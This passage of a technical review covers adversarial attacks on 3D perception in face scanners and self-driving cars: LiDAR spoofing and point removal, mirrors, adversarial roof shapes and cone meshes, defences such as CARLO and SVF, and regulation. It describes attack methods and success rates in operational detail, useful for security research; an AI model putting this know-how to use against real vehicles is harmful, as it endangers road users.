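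Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) fooled another product, a widely used face-authentication system for businesses, by showing it video on a custom-built screen. That system relied on near-infrared images and had no advanced anti-spoofing, so its failure is weak evidence about depth cameras. Wang and colleagues also report that researchers have tried to unlock phones, including the iPhone 11, with adversarial objects worn on the face. This does not mean that any phone unlocked, and these attempts did not test the projected-light attack.

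To use Li and colleagues' impersonation attack on a phone, an attacker would have to interfere with the phone's infrared pattern and match the enrolled owner's face, not a random person's. The attack would also have to work without access to the recogniser's gradients, pass any liveness check and succeed before the phone stops accepting attempts. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on a phone. Li and colleagues write that their approach can extend to infrared scanners, but they physically tested it only on the system they had built.

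## LiDAR perception in self-driving cars: false laser returns and placed objects

A self-driving car's LiDAR is harder to reach than a face scanner because it moves with the car. Researchers have attacked it by sending false laser light into the sensor or by placing objects where the sensor's own light will hit them.

### Finding a car instead of naming a shape

A shape classifier assigns one label to one object, while a detector takes a scan of a street and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, size, heading, class and confidence score. The list can have any length, so the detector can make two basic errors. It can report a car that does not exist, which may make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, or it can miss a real car.

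Whether a box counts as correct depends on its overlap with the true one, measured as intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{volume inside both boxes}}{\text{volume inside at least one box}}.$$

For cars, the usual overlap threshold is 0.7. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and the predicted box is the right size but half a metre too far forward. The overlap is 3.5/4.5, or 0.78, so the detection counts. If the box is a metre too far forward, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6, and the car counts as missed, although most people would say the detector had found it.

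In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) sort detectors into three designs and attack one detector of each. The detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, flattens the point cloud into a grid seen from above. PointPillars divides space into vertical columns and computes features for each. PointRCNN works on the points directly.

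### What an attacker can change

A LiDAR measures distance along a fixed set of directions. If a pulse leaves at horizontal angle θ and vertical angle φ and the sensor computes a distance *r*, the point is

$$(x,y,z)=r\,(\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\ \cos\varphi\sin\theta,\ \sin\varphi).$$

The sensor sets each point's angles, so a spoofer can only falsify the range *r*, and only in part of the sensor's view. The spoofer cannot slide a point sideways along a car door, as the surface attacks on CAD models do. It also places points imprecisely and cannot control how the rest of the scene changes as the car drives on.

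Spoofing can, however, change the measured distance almost without restriction. Where the nearest surface is a wall 30 metres away, spoofing can make the sensor report an obstacle at 6 metres, a change of 24 metres. The common limit of 0.05 on shapes of radius 1 would allow a change of only about 11 centimetres on a car 4.5 metres long. Spoofing is therefore closer to the attacks that PointGuard and PointCert cover, in which a few points may change by any amount. Those points can be a tiny share of the total. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) models Waymo's sensor with 2,651 horizontal steps and 64 beams, or about 170,000 directions per sweep, so sixty false points would affect fewer than 0.04% of them.

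### Apollo: replayed points fail, optimised points succeed

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Apollo report an obstacle a few metres ahead of the car. They first recorded false points from a spoofed sensor and replayed them unchanged. They then moved the recordings to 100 angles around the car and tried 100 random arrangements of points. Apollo reported no obstacle in any of these tests.

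To do better, they used knowledge of how Apollo processes a sweep:

1. Apollo divides the road into 512 × 512 cells seen from above and describes each by eight numbers, such as its highest point, its average height and its number of points.
2. A neural network gives each cell a probability of belonging to an obstacle (its objectness) and a confidence score (its positiveness).
3. The software drops cells with an objectness of 0.5 or less, groups the others into candidate obstacles, and drops groups whose average positiveness is 0.1 or less.

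The attack, Adv-LiDAR, starts from a recorded set of false points and adjusts only three things: the angle, the distance and a scale factor for height. This keeps the result close to what the spoofer can produce. The search minimises

$$\sum_{c}\big(1-\mathrm{pos}(c)\,\mathrm{obj}(c)\big)\,M(c),$$

where *c* runs over the cells and the weight *M* is largest at the place where the attacker wants the obstacle. A cell with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 contributes 0.28 times its weight, while a cell with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 contributes 0.98 times its weight.

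Gradient search alone did badly because the attack's loss function is bumpy over short distances and almost flat over long ones. The search gets stuck in a dip if its steps are small and follows misleading slopes if they are large. Cao and colleagues started the search from a grid of angles and distances, which raised the average success rate over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the success rate was about 75%.

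Cao and colleagues used 20 false points to create a phantom obstacle that contained 283 points in total. Most of the others were ordinary reflections from the ground. Seen from above, a point on the road and a point a metre above it fall into the same cell, and the eight numbers that describe the cell keep little of the difference in height. Cao and colleagues suggest filtering out ground reflections before points are grouped into cells, or using an input that keeps more of the height information.

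The attack often kept working as the car moved. A set of 60 false points optimised for one sweep still succeeded more than 75% of the time on average over the next 15 sweeps, or about a second and a half. But all 300 sweeps tested came from a single 30-second recording of local roads, and the attacker knew Apollo's network and software. Cao and colleagues ran the laser experiments indoors, then added the false points to the recorded road data by computer. They write that their results do not directly show that the attack is practical on a road.

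The optimised points also did not transfer to other models. Sun and colleagues found that none of the 20 sets that fooled a later version of Apollo worked on PointPillars or PointRCNN.

### Phantoms that break the rules of occlusion

Sixty points are enough to imitate a car just ahead, although a real one returns about 2,000. Sun and colleagues found that real cars return equally few points when they are partly hidden behind something else or far away, and a useful detector has to recognise cars in both situations.

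They then tested whether the detectors' output depends on why points are missing. They picked 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved each car's points to 5 to 8 metres ahead of the sensor, with nothing in between. They did the same with 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away. All three detectors reported every moved car. The confidence score changed by less than 10% for 99.5% of the hidden cars, and by less than 7.5% for 99.5% of the distant ones.

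No real car could produce such data. When nothing blocks the sensor's view of a car 6 metres away, its pulses hit the car's whole near side, and none pass through it to the road behind. Sun and colleagues suggest that the detectors don't account for this because they build their features from small neighbourhoods. A partly hidden car and the van in front of it may be several metres apart, so the network learns to infer the whole car from the visible part alone. The detectors also respond in much the same way wherever an object stands, which is normally an advantage.

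This leads to an attack that needs no gradient and no knowledge of the detector. The attacker takes the points of a hidden or distant car, or computes them from a 3D model. The attacker then reduces them to what a spoofer can produce and makes them appear close ahead. With more than 60 points, the success rate exceeded 80% on all three detectors. One set of 38 points fooled all three. When the points were misplaced by about 10 centimetres, the success rate was still around 70%.

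The evaluation covered about 15,000 KITTI sweeps, but Sun and colleagues inserted the points digitally, within limits they had measured on a spoofed sensor. Their physical tests were preliminary and took place in a laboratory.

Sun and colleagues tried adversarial training, but it helped little. Adding phantoms to the training scenes and retraining two detectors lowered the attack's success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Accuracy on the hardest real cars fell by more than 10%. This trade-off is predictable because a phantom has the same points as some real hidden car, so a network that learns to reject the phantom from those points alone will also reject the real car. Sun and colleagues also attacked partly trained versions of both detectors, and the attack worked better as the detectors became more accurate.

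### CARLO: checking whether light passed through the car

CARLO, the first of Sun and colleagues' two defences, leaves the detector unchanged and examines each box that it reports. It uses two tests.

The slower test divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and works out which of them the sensor's light passed through. Those cells must be empty. Its score is

$$f=\frac{\text{cells that light passed through}}{\text{all cells in the box}}.$$

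A box 4 metres long, 1.75 wide and 1.5 high has 16 × 7 × 6 = 672 cells. If it contains a real car, the car's near side blocks the laser light from most of the interior. Perhaps 150 cells are free, which gives a score of 150/672 = 0.22. If the box instead contains 60 false points, nearly all the light continues to the road behind. With 590 free cells, the score is 590/672 = 0.88. On KITTI data, the scores of real and phantom cars did not overlap, even after Sun and colleagues allowed for errors in the position of the box.

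The quicker test only counts points. Of all the points in the directions that the box covers, it computes the share that lie behind the box:

$$g=\frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{in front}}+N_{\text{inside}}+N_{\text{behind}}}.$$

A real car with 2,000 points inside its box and 100 behind it scores 0.05, while a phantom with 60 inside and 1,900 behind scores 0.97. Reflections from the ground make this score less precise, so real and phantom cars overlap in the middle of the range. CARLO therefore accepts boxes with clearly low scores, rejects those with high ones, and runs a slower test only on the doubtful ones. The slower test takes about 100 milliseconds per car and the quicker one about 5. Together they average 8.5 milliseconds, which implies that only about one box in thirty needs both.

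CARLO cut the mean success rate of the attack from about 80% to 5.5%. At the largest attack size, 200 points, the rate stayed below 9.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were phantoms, and the few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. Accuracy on ordinary scenes rose slightly because CARLO also removed some mistakes there, such as a flower bed that a detector had reported as a car.

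### SVF: giving the network the sensor's view

Sequential view fusion (SVF), the second defence, builds the same information into the detector. It arranges the points into an image as seen from the sensor, with one column for each horizontal angle and one row for each vertical angle. In this view, a hidden car appears next to whatever hides it, even if the two are far apart in space. A phantom appears as scattered nearby points among pixels of the distant background.

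Two earlier designs had already combined this front view with a 3D or top-down view. Sun and colleagues rebuilt both and found them as vulnerable as PointPillars alone, because the networks learned to rely mostly on the other view. SVF makes the front view harder to ignore by using it first:

1. A segmentation network, which labels individual points instead of drawing boxes, processes the front view and gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle.
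2. SVF attaches this probability to the point's 3D coordinates.
3. An ordinary detector, such as PointPillars, finds the boxes from these extended points.

With SVF, the mean attack success rate fell to about 2.3% and stayed below 4.5% at the largest attack size. Unlike CARLO, SVF requires retraining and reduces accuracy somewhat. On cars of medium difficulty, average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cars and false detections, dropped from 76.9 to 74.1 for PointPillars and from 78.6 to 76.6 for PointRCNN. Sun and colleagues' claim that SVF does not sacrifice performance is therefore slightly overstated.

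### Did the attacker know about these defences?

Sun also led the adaptive attack that reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to zero in the same year. The LiDAR study includes adaptive tests of both CARLO and SVF. Against CARLO, the attacker tried to make the phantom's box as small as possible so that it would contain less free space, but the attack failed. Against SVF, the attacker tried to raise the probabilities from the segmentation network, but the average for a phantom never reached 0.2, while real cars averaged about 0.73.

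These tests gave the attacker little freedom, since both attacks could only rotate a fixed set of false points around the sensor and change their distance from it. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure against CARLO to this restriction, because moving the points as a whole hardly changes the size of the box. An attacker could instead search through thousands of arrangements of points and keep the ones that score best against the defence.

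Both defences also rely largely on a more basic assumption, that phantoms are sparse, which has not held up well. Sun and colleagues assumed at most 200 false points because of the equipment they had. According to Zhang and colleagues, PLA-LiDAR, an attack that Jin, Ji and colleagues published in 2023, can inject up to 4,200 points, and PhantomLidar, from 2025, has injected 16,000. A phantom with 2,000 well-placed points could block nearly every direction that a real car would block. This would leave little free space inside the box and few points behind it, so CARLO would have much less to detect. The 5.5% result is therefore good evidence that CARLO works against sparse phantoms, but only weak evidence that it would work against dense ones.

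### Making real obstacles disappear

CARLO examines only the boxes that a detector reports, so it cannot help if a real car produces no box. *You Can't See Me* (2022), another study led by Cao, introduced physical removal attacks, which use laser spoofing to remove a real obstacle's points from the sensor data. Earlier work on hiding objects had mostly tried to lower the detector's performance, but a removal attack can hide an obstacle even from a perfect detector because the points never reach the software.

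An attacker can remove real points because a LiDAR does not report all the light it receives. It normally keeps one or two echoes per direction, and both the sensor and later software discard returns that look invalid. False light can displace or spoil the true echo, so that direction appears empty. The attacker can delete everything in the target's direction without knowing anything about the network, whereas the saliency attacks on shape classifiers required finding the 200 points that mattered most.

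Sato, Suzuki and colleagues studied removal attacks on fast and distant vehicles in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2025). Zhang and colleagues, who built their simulation on these measurements, report that the attack removed 97% to 100% of the points in sectors of up to 40 degrees, and 90% in sectors of 50 or 60 degrees. In some sweeps the attack failed to start, and how often this happened depended on the distance. A car may therefore be visible for part of the approach even when the removal rate is 100%.

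### What newer sensors change

Cao et al. and Sun et al. both tested their lasers on the same 16-beam sensor. It fires its pulses in a regular order, so an attacker can predict when to send a false return to make a point appear in a chosen place. Cao et al. therefore proposed making the order unpredictable, or giving each pulse a random shape and accepting only echoes that match it.

Some newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses or make the pulses recognisable. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) compared nine older and newer sensors and found that both features hinder the injection of false returns. An attacker who cannot predict the sensor's timing can still produce stray points, but cannot easily arrange them in the shape of a car. Results from the old sensor therefore do not apply to every car with a LiDAR.

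Removal needs less precision than injection, because the attacker only has to spoil a measurement, not replace it with a chosen one. The same study describes a removal attack that also works on newer sensors. Injection has become much more powerful against sensors that fire predictably but harder against those that do not. Removal remains a threat to both, and a defence that only looks for phantom cars will not detect it.

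### Shapes on the roof

An attacker can also fool LiDAR by placing an object in the scene, without interfering with the laser light. Tu, Ren and colleagues designed a 3D shape that hides a car from LiDAR detectors when placed on the car's roof (*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, 2020). They meant the same shape to work on any car and reported an 80% success rate on recorded road scenes with a simulated sensor.

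The shape produces only points that a real surface could produce. If a pulse travels in direction *u* and hits a flat triangle with corner *t* and perpendicular direction *n*, the measured distance is

$$r=\frac{n\cdot t}{n\cdot u}.$$

Moving the triangle changes the distance *r* smoothly. For a surface tilted by 60 degrees to the pulse, a shift of 1 centimetre along *n* changes *r* by 2 centimetres. An attacker with access to the detector can therefore trace the gradient of its confidence score back through the points to the corners of the shape.

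CARLO would not catch this attack either. The car and the object on its roof are both solid, so no light passes through them, and when the attack succeeds, the detector reports no box for CARLO to check. Unlike laser removal, the roof object leaves the car's own points in the data. These points still outline the car, so a better detector could in principle use them.

### Mirrors

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, use plain mirrors, which need no laser and no knowledge of the detector. Most surfaces scatter light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor. A mirror sends nearly all of it in one direction. If that direction leads to open space, nothing comes back and the mirror itself is invisible to the LiDAR. If it leads to another object, the light can return by the same path, and the sensor computes

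$$d_{\text{measured}}=d_{\text{sensor to mirror}}+d_{\text{mirror to object}}.$$

The calculation treats the light's path as straight. If the two distances are 5 and 4 metres, the sensor reports a point 9 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing.

Yahia and colleagues tested both effects outdoors, in a car park and on an adjacent campus road in dry weather. In the removal test, the car stood still with a traffic cone ahead of it and a mirror in between. The cone disappeared from the point cloud in every set-up they tried, although they ran each one only twice, for ten seconds. A board would also have hidden the cone, but it would have shown up as an obstacle itself. The mirror is dangerous because it did not show up, so the car's map of occupied space showed a clear road where the cone and mirror stood.

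To test the phantom, Yahia and colleagues drove at no more than 8 km/h with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and a detector called CenterPoint. A sparse group of mirrored points appeared as an object of unknown type. As the group became denser, the detector labelled it a car, first with 65% confidence and then with 74%. The vehicle also stopped for such phantoms when driving itself. The paper's collisions happened only in the CARLA simulator, where the team generated the phantoms from formulas fitted to the outdoor data.

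These results are among the most direct physical evidence in this field because a real car ran complete driving software outdoors, but they come from one sensor, one site and speeds between walking and cycling pace. The formulas are weaker evidence. Yahia and colleagues report almost perfect fits for selected runs, but their formula for the number of phantom points had an R² as low as 0.70 in some set-ups (1 is a perfect fit).

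Mirrored phantoms may also be difficult for CARLO. Each one is a reflection of a real object, so its points can be as dense as those of a real surface, and the mirror blocks the laser light that hits it from reaching anything behind it. Yahia and colleagues did not test CARLO, but they tried a thermal camera, which showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on the warmer road and nothing at the phantom's position. They also suggest comparing the LiDAR with other sensors and training a network to recognise mirror-like returns from their strength and shape. They did not run any of these defences as part of the driving software.

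### ATLAS: nine detectors under attack over time

Researchers tested most of these attacks on single sweeps and on detectors from 2020 or earlier. Newer detectors often combine several sweeps, which might help them detect when a car suddenly appears or vanishes. Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS to test this. It uses 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of road recordings. Each drive has 12 attacked versions, six with injection and six with removal, for a total of more than 460,000 point clouds. The attacks switch on and off every 32 sweeps, or about 3.2 seconds.

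To simulate an injection attack, ATLAS copies the points of a real car from another recording into the scene, in three sizes from 100 to 1,000 points. This phantom car either keeps its position relative to the moving car or stays in one place on the road. ATLAS removes any real points that the phantom would hide and any phantom points that real objects would hide. To simulate a removal attack, it tracks a real car and deletes points in a sector around it at the rates Sato and colleagues measured.

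These are the results for four of the 12 versions. Clean accuracy is Waymo's score out of 100, and the other columns give the attack success rate:

| Detector | Sweeps used | Clean accuracy | Phantom moves with the car, 100–200 points | Phantom fixed on the road, 500–1,000 points | Removal, 20° sector | Removal, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 11% | 32% | 100% | 77% |
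| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 11% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 7% | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 12% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 12% | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 12% | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 13% | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 14% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 14% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Removing points worked far better than injecting them. The 20-degree version deletes every point in the sector, and even detectors that had detected the car moments before nearly always missed it. The wider sectors leave about a tenth of the points, which was enough for PTT to find half of the targets.

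Phantoms barely change ordinary accuracy scores, because one false car ahead of the vehicle has little effect on an average over all the cars in a drive. MSF-8f accepted 54% of the large phantoms fixed on the road, yet its accuracy with these phantoms present was 74.1, only 0.3 below its clean score.

The reported success rates can overstate how often cars are hidden. A removal counts as successful if no detected box overlaps the true one by at least 0.7, so a car that the detector finds but places a metre off counts as hidden. The same threshold can understate injection success because it excludes phantoms that the detector reports in slightly the wrong place. The removal rates also leave out sweeps in which the simulated attack failed to start. Everything in ATLAS is simulated from earlier measurements, and Zhang and colleagues say they still need to check the simulations against real spoofing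 equipment.

### Are better detectors easier to fool?

Zhang and colleagues mainly conclude that detectors with higher clean accuracy resist removal better but accept more phantoms. This would extend what Sun and colleagues saw during training in 2020. However, the table suggests that the number of sweeps matters more than accuracy. DSVT uses one sweep and is almost as accurate as MSF-8f, but it accepted 37% of the large phantoms on the road, while MSF-8f accepted 54%. CenterPoint-4f is less accurate than CenterFormer but still accepted more of them. The five single-sweep detectors accepted between 32% and 37%, and the four multi-sweep detectors between 45% and 54%. The nine detectors are also not independent, since MSF and PTT both start from the boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes.

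The multi-sweep detectors still depend mostly on the latest sweep. With CenterPoint-4f and a 40-degree removal sector, the attack's success rate rose from zero to about 47% in the first attacked sweep and reached about 90% once all four sweeps were affected. It fell to about 15% after one clean sweep, although the other three still lacked the car. This limits the harm from a brief attack, but earlier sweeps that contain the car give little protection while the attack continues.

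Zhang and colleagues argue that a common training method makes detectors vulnerable to phantom objects. To give a detector more examples, developers copy cars from some training scenes and paste them into others, often without checking whether a real laser scan could have produced the result. An injected phantom is much like these pasted cars, so the detector has in effect learned to accept it.

The explanation is plausible, but ATLAS tests it only indirectly. The experiment added a memory module to PHiM that predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied, and trained both versions on a twentieth of the Waymo data. The module made removal slightly less successful and injection slightly more successful, by about 2.4 percentage points on average over the six versions. ATLAS argues that the pasted cars must be responsible, since PHiM processes one sweep at a time, so errors could not have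 built up over several. A direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted cars. ATLAS also does not test CARLO or SVF, so it is still unknown how well either would work against phantoms of up to 1,000 points that respect occlusion.

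## From a perception error to a decision about deployment

A detector that misses a car in one LiDAR sweep has not yet caused an accident. Several other programs lie between the detector and the brakes, and each can correct the error, pass it on or make it worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences to find out which errors get all the way through. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in security research.)

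### From the detector to the brakes

Most self-driving software works in stages:

1. Detection finds the objects in each LiDAR sweep or camera picture.
2. Fusion combines the results from different sensors.
3. Tracking links detections over time and estimates each object's speed.
4. Prediction extends each object's path a few seconds into the future.
5. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed.
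6. Control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position from its last position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the next detection. If no detection arrives, the tracker relies on the prediction for a while. Suppose a vehicle is closing in on a car 20 metres ahead at 10 metres per second, and the detector misses the car for three sweeps, or 0.3 seconds. The tracker still reports a car, now 17 metres ahead, and the vehicle can brake for it.

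Longer gaps are more dangerous. If the tracker drops an object after five misses in a row, an attack that works in 90% of sweeps has a 59% chance of hiding the car for any given five. An attack that works in half the sweeps has a 3% chance. (This assumes that the sweeps are independent. In practice, misses can come in streaks, which helps the attacker.)

Trackers usually require several detections before they accept a new object, so a phantom in a single sweep has little effect. But once a tracker has accepted a phantom, it keeps the phantom through sweeps in which the spoofing fails.

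Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who wants to cause a crash or hard braking generally has to control the error precisely, sustain it over many sweeps and place it close to the vehicle. These requirements conflict. A phantom less than 5 metres ahead would trigger hard braking, but a real object at that distance returns so many points that it is hard to imitate, especially on newer sensors. A more distant phantom is easier to create but less urgent for the planner.

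Instead of placing a phantom right in front of the car, an attacker can make one at medium range appear to move. The prediction stage may then forecast that the phantom will enter the car's path, causing the planner to brake. Zhang and colleagues consider this more feasible, but the movement has to stay consistent across frames. Earlier work found it much harder to mislead a predictor for six frames than for one.

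Details of the software can also stop an attack. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that small detection errors make the software predict that the car will pull out. Baidu's Apollo may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly, in which case the parked car would not trigger the false prediction. Apollo also smooths each object's path before predicting where the object will go.

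Other errors grow as later stages of the system process them. In an experiment on recorded road data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the predictor to use. In another experiment, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second relative to the camera, and the fused detector missed a vehicle just 10 metres ahead. They inserted both errors by computer, and no vehicle had to react to them, so the experiments demonstrate a mechanism but don't show that it would cause a crash. The rest of their analysis is also qualitative and identifies the conditions for harm without giving probabilities.

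### When a fooled detector changes nothing

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much perception error the later stages of a driving system can tolerate. They studied printed patterns that hide stop signs from camera-based detectors. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack and detector, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then used these rates in a simulation of a vehicle with tracking, planning and control.

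The attacks hid the sign from the detector between 5% and 71% of the time. But the vehicle never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because the attacks worked at distances that didn't affect whether it stopped. At 30 mph, the braking distance is about 15 metres, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the vehicle to stop.

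Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the vehicle's braking distance and how large the sign appears as the vehicle approaches. This raised the violation rate by around 70%, which must mean percentage points if the rate started at zero. The original attacks failed because of their design, so a zero rate for them is not a general measure of the vehicle's safety.

The simulation dropped detections at random, frame by frame, which may also have made the tracker look better than it is. A real pattern might hide the sign for many frames in a row. The study covers only cameras and stop signs, but it still gives good reason to doubt that the success rates of LiDAR attacks on single sweeps translate directly into collisions.

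### Sensor fusion and the object that defeats it

Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. Fusion should help because an attack that fools the LiDAR may not affect the camera, but how much it helps depends on the rule for combining their outputs.

Suppose an attack hides a car from the LiDAR 90% of the time, and the camera independently misses it 10% of the time. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses the car 9% of the time. If both sensors must detect the car, the system misses it 91% of the time. The second rule is better against phantom objects, because it rejects them unless the camera also falsely detects them, while the first rule accepts every phantom that the LiDAR detects.

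Using a neural network to fuse sensor data does not guarantee protection either. LoGoNet, the detector in ATLAS that also used a camera, did no better than the others when an attack emptied a 20-degree sector.

An attacker can also exploit the way fusion compares sensors. A common check projects the LiDAR's box into the camera image and measures its overlap with the camera's box. If an attacker makes a car 20 metres away appear at 17 metres along the same line of sight, its projected box becomes about 18% wider and taller. The overlap is still 72%, so the check may pass even though the distance is wrong. A second review, *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes these "frustum attacks", which keep the LiDAR data consistent with the camera. It examined 48 studies and found that most covered only one sensor. The review's own attack, which combines an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing,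 is a digital simulation, so it is weak evidence about a real vehicle.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors with a single object. An object's shape determines where LiDAR points fall and also how the object looks in a photograph, so changing the shape can affect both. The attack works as follows:

1. Start from a triangular mesh of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone.
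2. Simulate the camera picture and the LiDAR points that the object would produce in a recorded road scene.
3. Compute how each corner of the mesh affects the confidence of both detectors. Apollo's sorting of points into cells gives no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth approximation of whether a point lies in a cell.
4. Move the corners to lower both confidences, by at most 2 centimetres along each axis, and repeat.

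Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. No rule that merely combines the two outputs can then recover it. These are their main results:

| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone inserted into 100 recorded scenes | Both | Detected in all | Missed in all |
| Toy car inserted into 100 recorded scenes | Both | Detected in all | Missed in 91 to 97 |
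| 75-centimetre cube on a real road | LiDAR | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Cone on a miniature road | Both | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Simulated drives towards a cone at 30 km/h | Both | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

Random bumps of about the same average size fooled both detectors only 8% of the time, so the optimised shape matters more than roughness. Unlike most studies of adversarial shapes, this one also asked 105 people about the altered cone, and they judged it as innocent as an ordinary one.

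No single test covers the whole attack in the real world. The cube test used a real vehicle but no camera, because the researchers lost access to the vehicle. The miniature test used both sensors, but its positions correspond to a cone only 3 to 3.5 metres away. Cao and colleagues put the stopping distance at 25 mph at 7 metres, so a car at that speed would have to detect the cone from farther away. The simulated drives covered the approach and the vehicle's response, but used no real sensors. A crash into a plastic cone might do little damage, although an attacker could fill it with granite or put nails behind it.

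In the main tests, the attacker knew both detectors. Objects made for one pair of detectors fooled another pair about 75% of the time, but the four pairs were combinations of two LiDAR and two camera detectors, so in many of these transfers the object had to fool only one new network. Cao and colleagues did not test fusion by a neural network.

Cao and colleagues tested several defences. Smoothing the inputs with a median filter lowered the attack's success rate to 66%, and retraining a camera detector on adversarial examples lowered it to 69% in a separate test with a bench. These were static tests, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks can bypass the filter. They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions. An attacker would then have to fool more sensors at once, but this would not rule out an object that fools them all.

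### Has anyone used these attacks?

The attacks described so far are experiments, and none of the studies traces a real crash or break-in to an adversarial point cloud. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles, which the US road-safety regulator recorded between July 2021 and May 2024, as evidence that accidents have increased with deployment. They do not present these crashes as attacks. Criminals have fooled ordinary face checks with photographs and manipulated video, but those methods do not depend on a network misreading 3D points.

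The lack of known cases is some evidence that attackers rarely cause conspicuous crashes this way, but how strong depends on whether anyone would notice an attack. Laser light leaves no mark on the road, and the resulting error looks like an ordinary perception failure. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the raw sensor data from the seconds before the crash, but a crash report typically contains the time, place, speed and damage.

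If experts had examined all 617 crashes with a method that detects every attack and found none, attacks would probably account for less than 0.5% of such crashes. If the method detected only one attack in ten, the upper limit would be about 5%. If nobody looked for attacks, the 617 crashes give no upper limit. Needless braking that causes no collision may not appear in the records.

A lack of past attacks is weak evidence about future ones, because spoofing equipment has advanced from producing 200 false points to producing thousands within a few years. It also does not show that the perception software could withstand an attack, since someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler methods, such as dropping debris on the road.

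### What the rules cover

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate, but it does not prescribe a test or a maximum attack success rate.

This duty does not apply directly to most cars, because the EU's type-approval law for motor vehicles is in Section B of the Act's Annex I. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them. The high-risk requirements can still affect cars indirectly, because some of the listed provisions require the Commission to take them into account when it writes detailed rules under the vehicle laws.

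Face verification is largely outside Article 15 too. Annex III of the Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. The exclusion does not cover a system that searches a crowd for a face. Annex III also covers emotion recognition, so Article 15 could apply to expression recognisers like those Cengiz and colleagues attacked, if someone uses them to infer emotions.

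The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Section A of Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 15 will not start applying to cars under type approval on either date.

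Vehicle rules are more directly relevant to the problem but cover neural networks in less detail. UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to test their countermeasures. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, although its example is a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The regulation sets no minimum robust accuracy for detectors.

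A UN regulation on automated driving is close to adoption. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. But in a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft, numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object by the end of January 2027.

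The draft requires a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes a parallel proposal that also requires virtual, track and real-world tests, and monitoring after deployment. Evidence about adversarial attacks would fit naturally in a safety case.

Two other documents, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434, are voluntary unless a contract or law refers to them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, mainly errors and inadequate performance in AI components. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. An adversarial object is relevant to both, because it is a deliberate attack that exploits inadequate performance.

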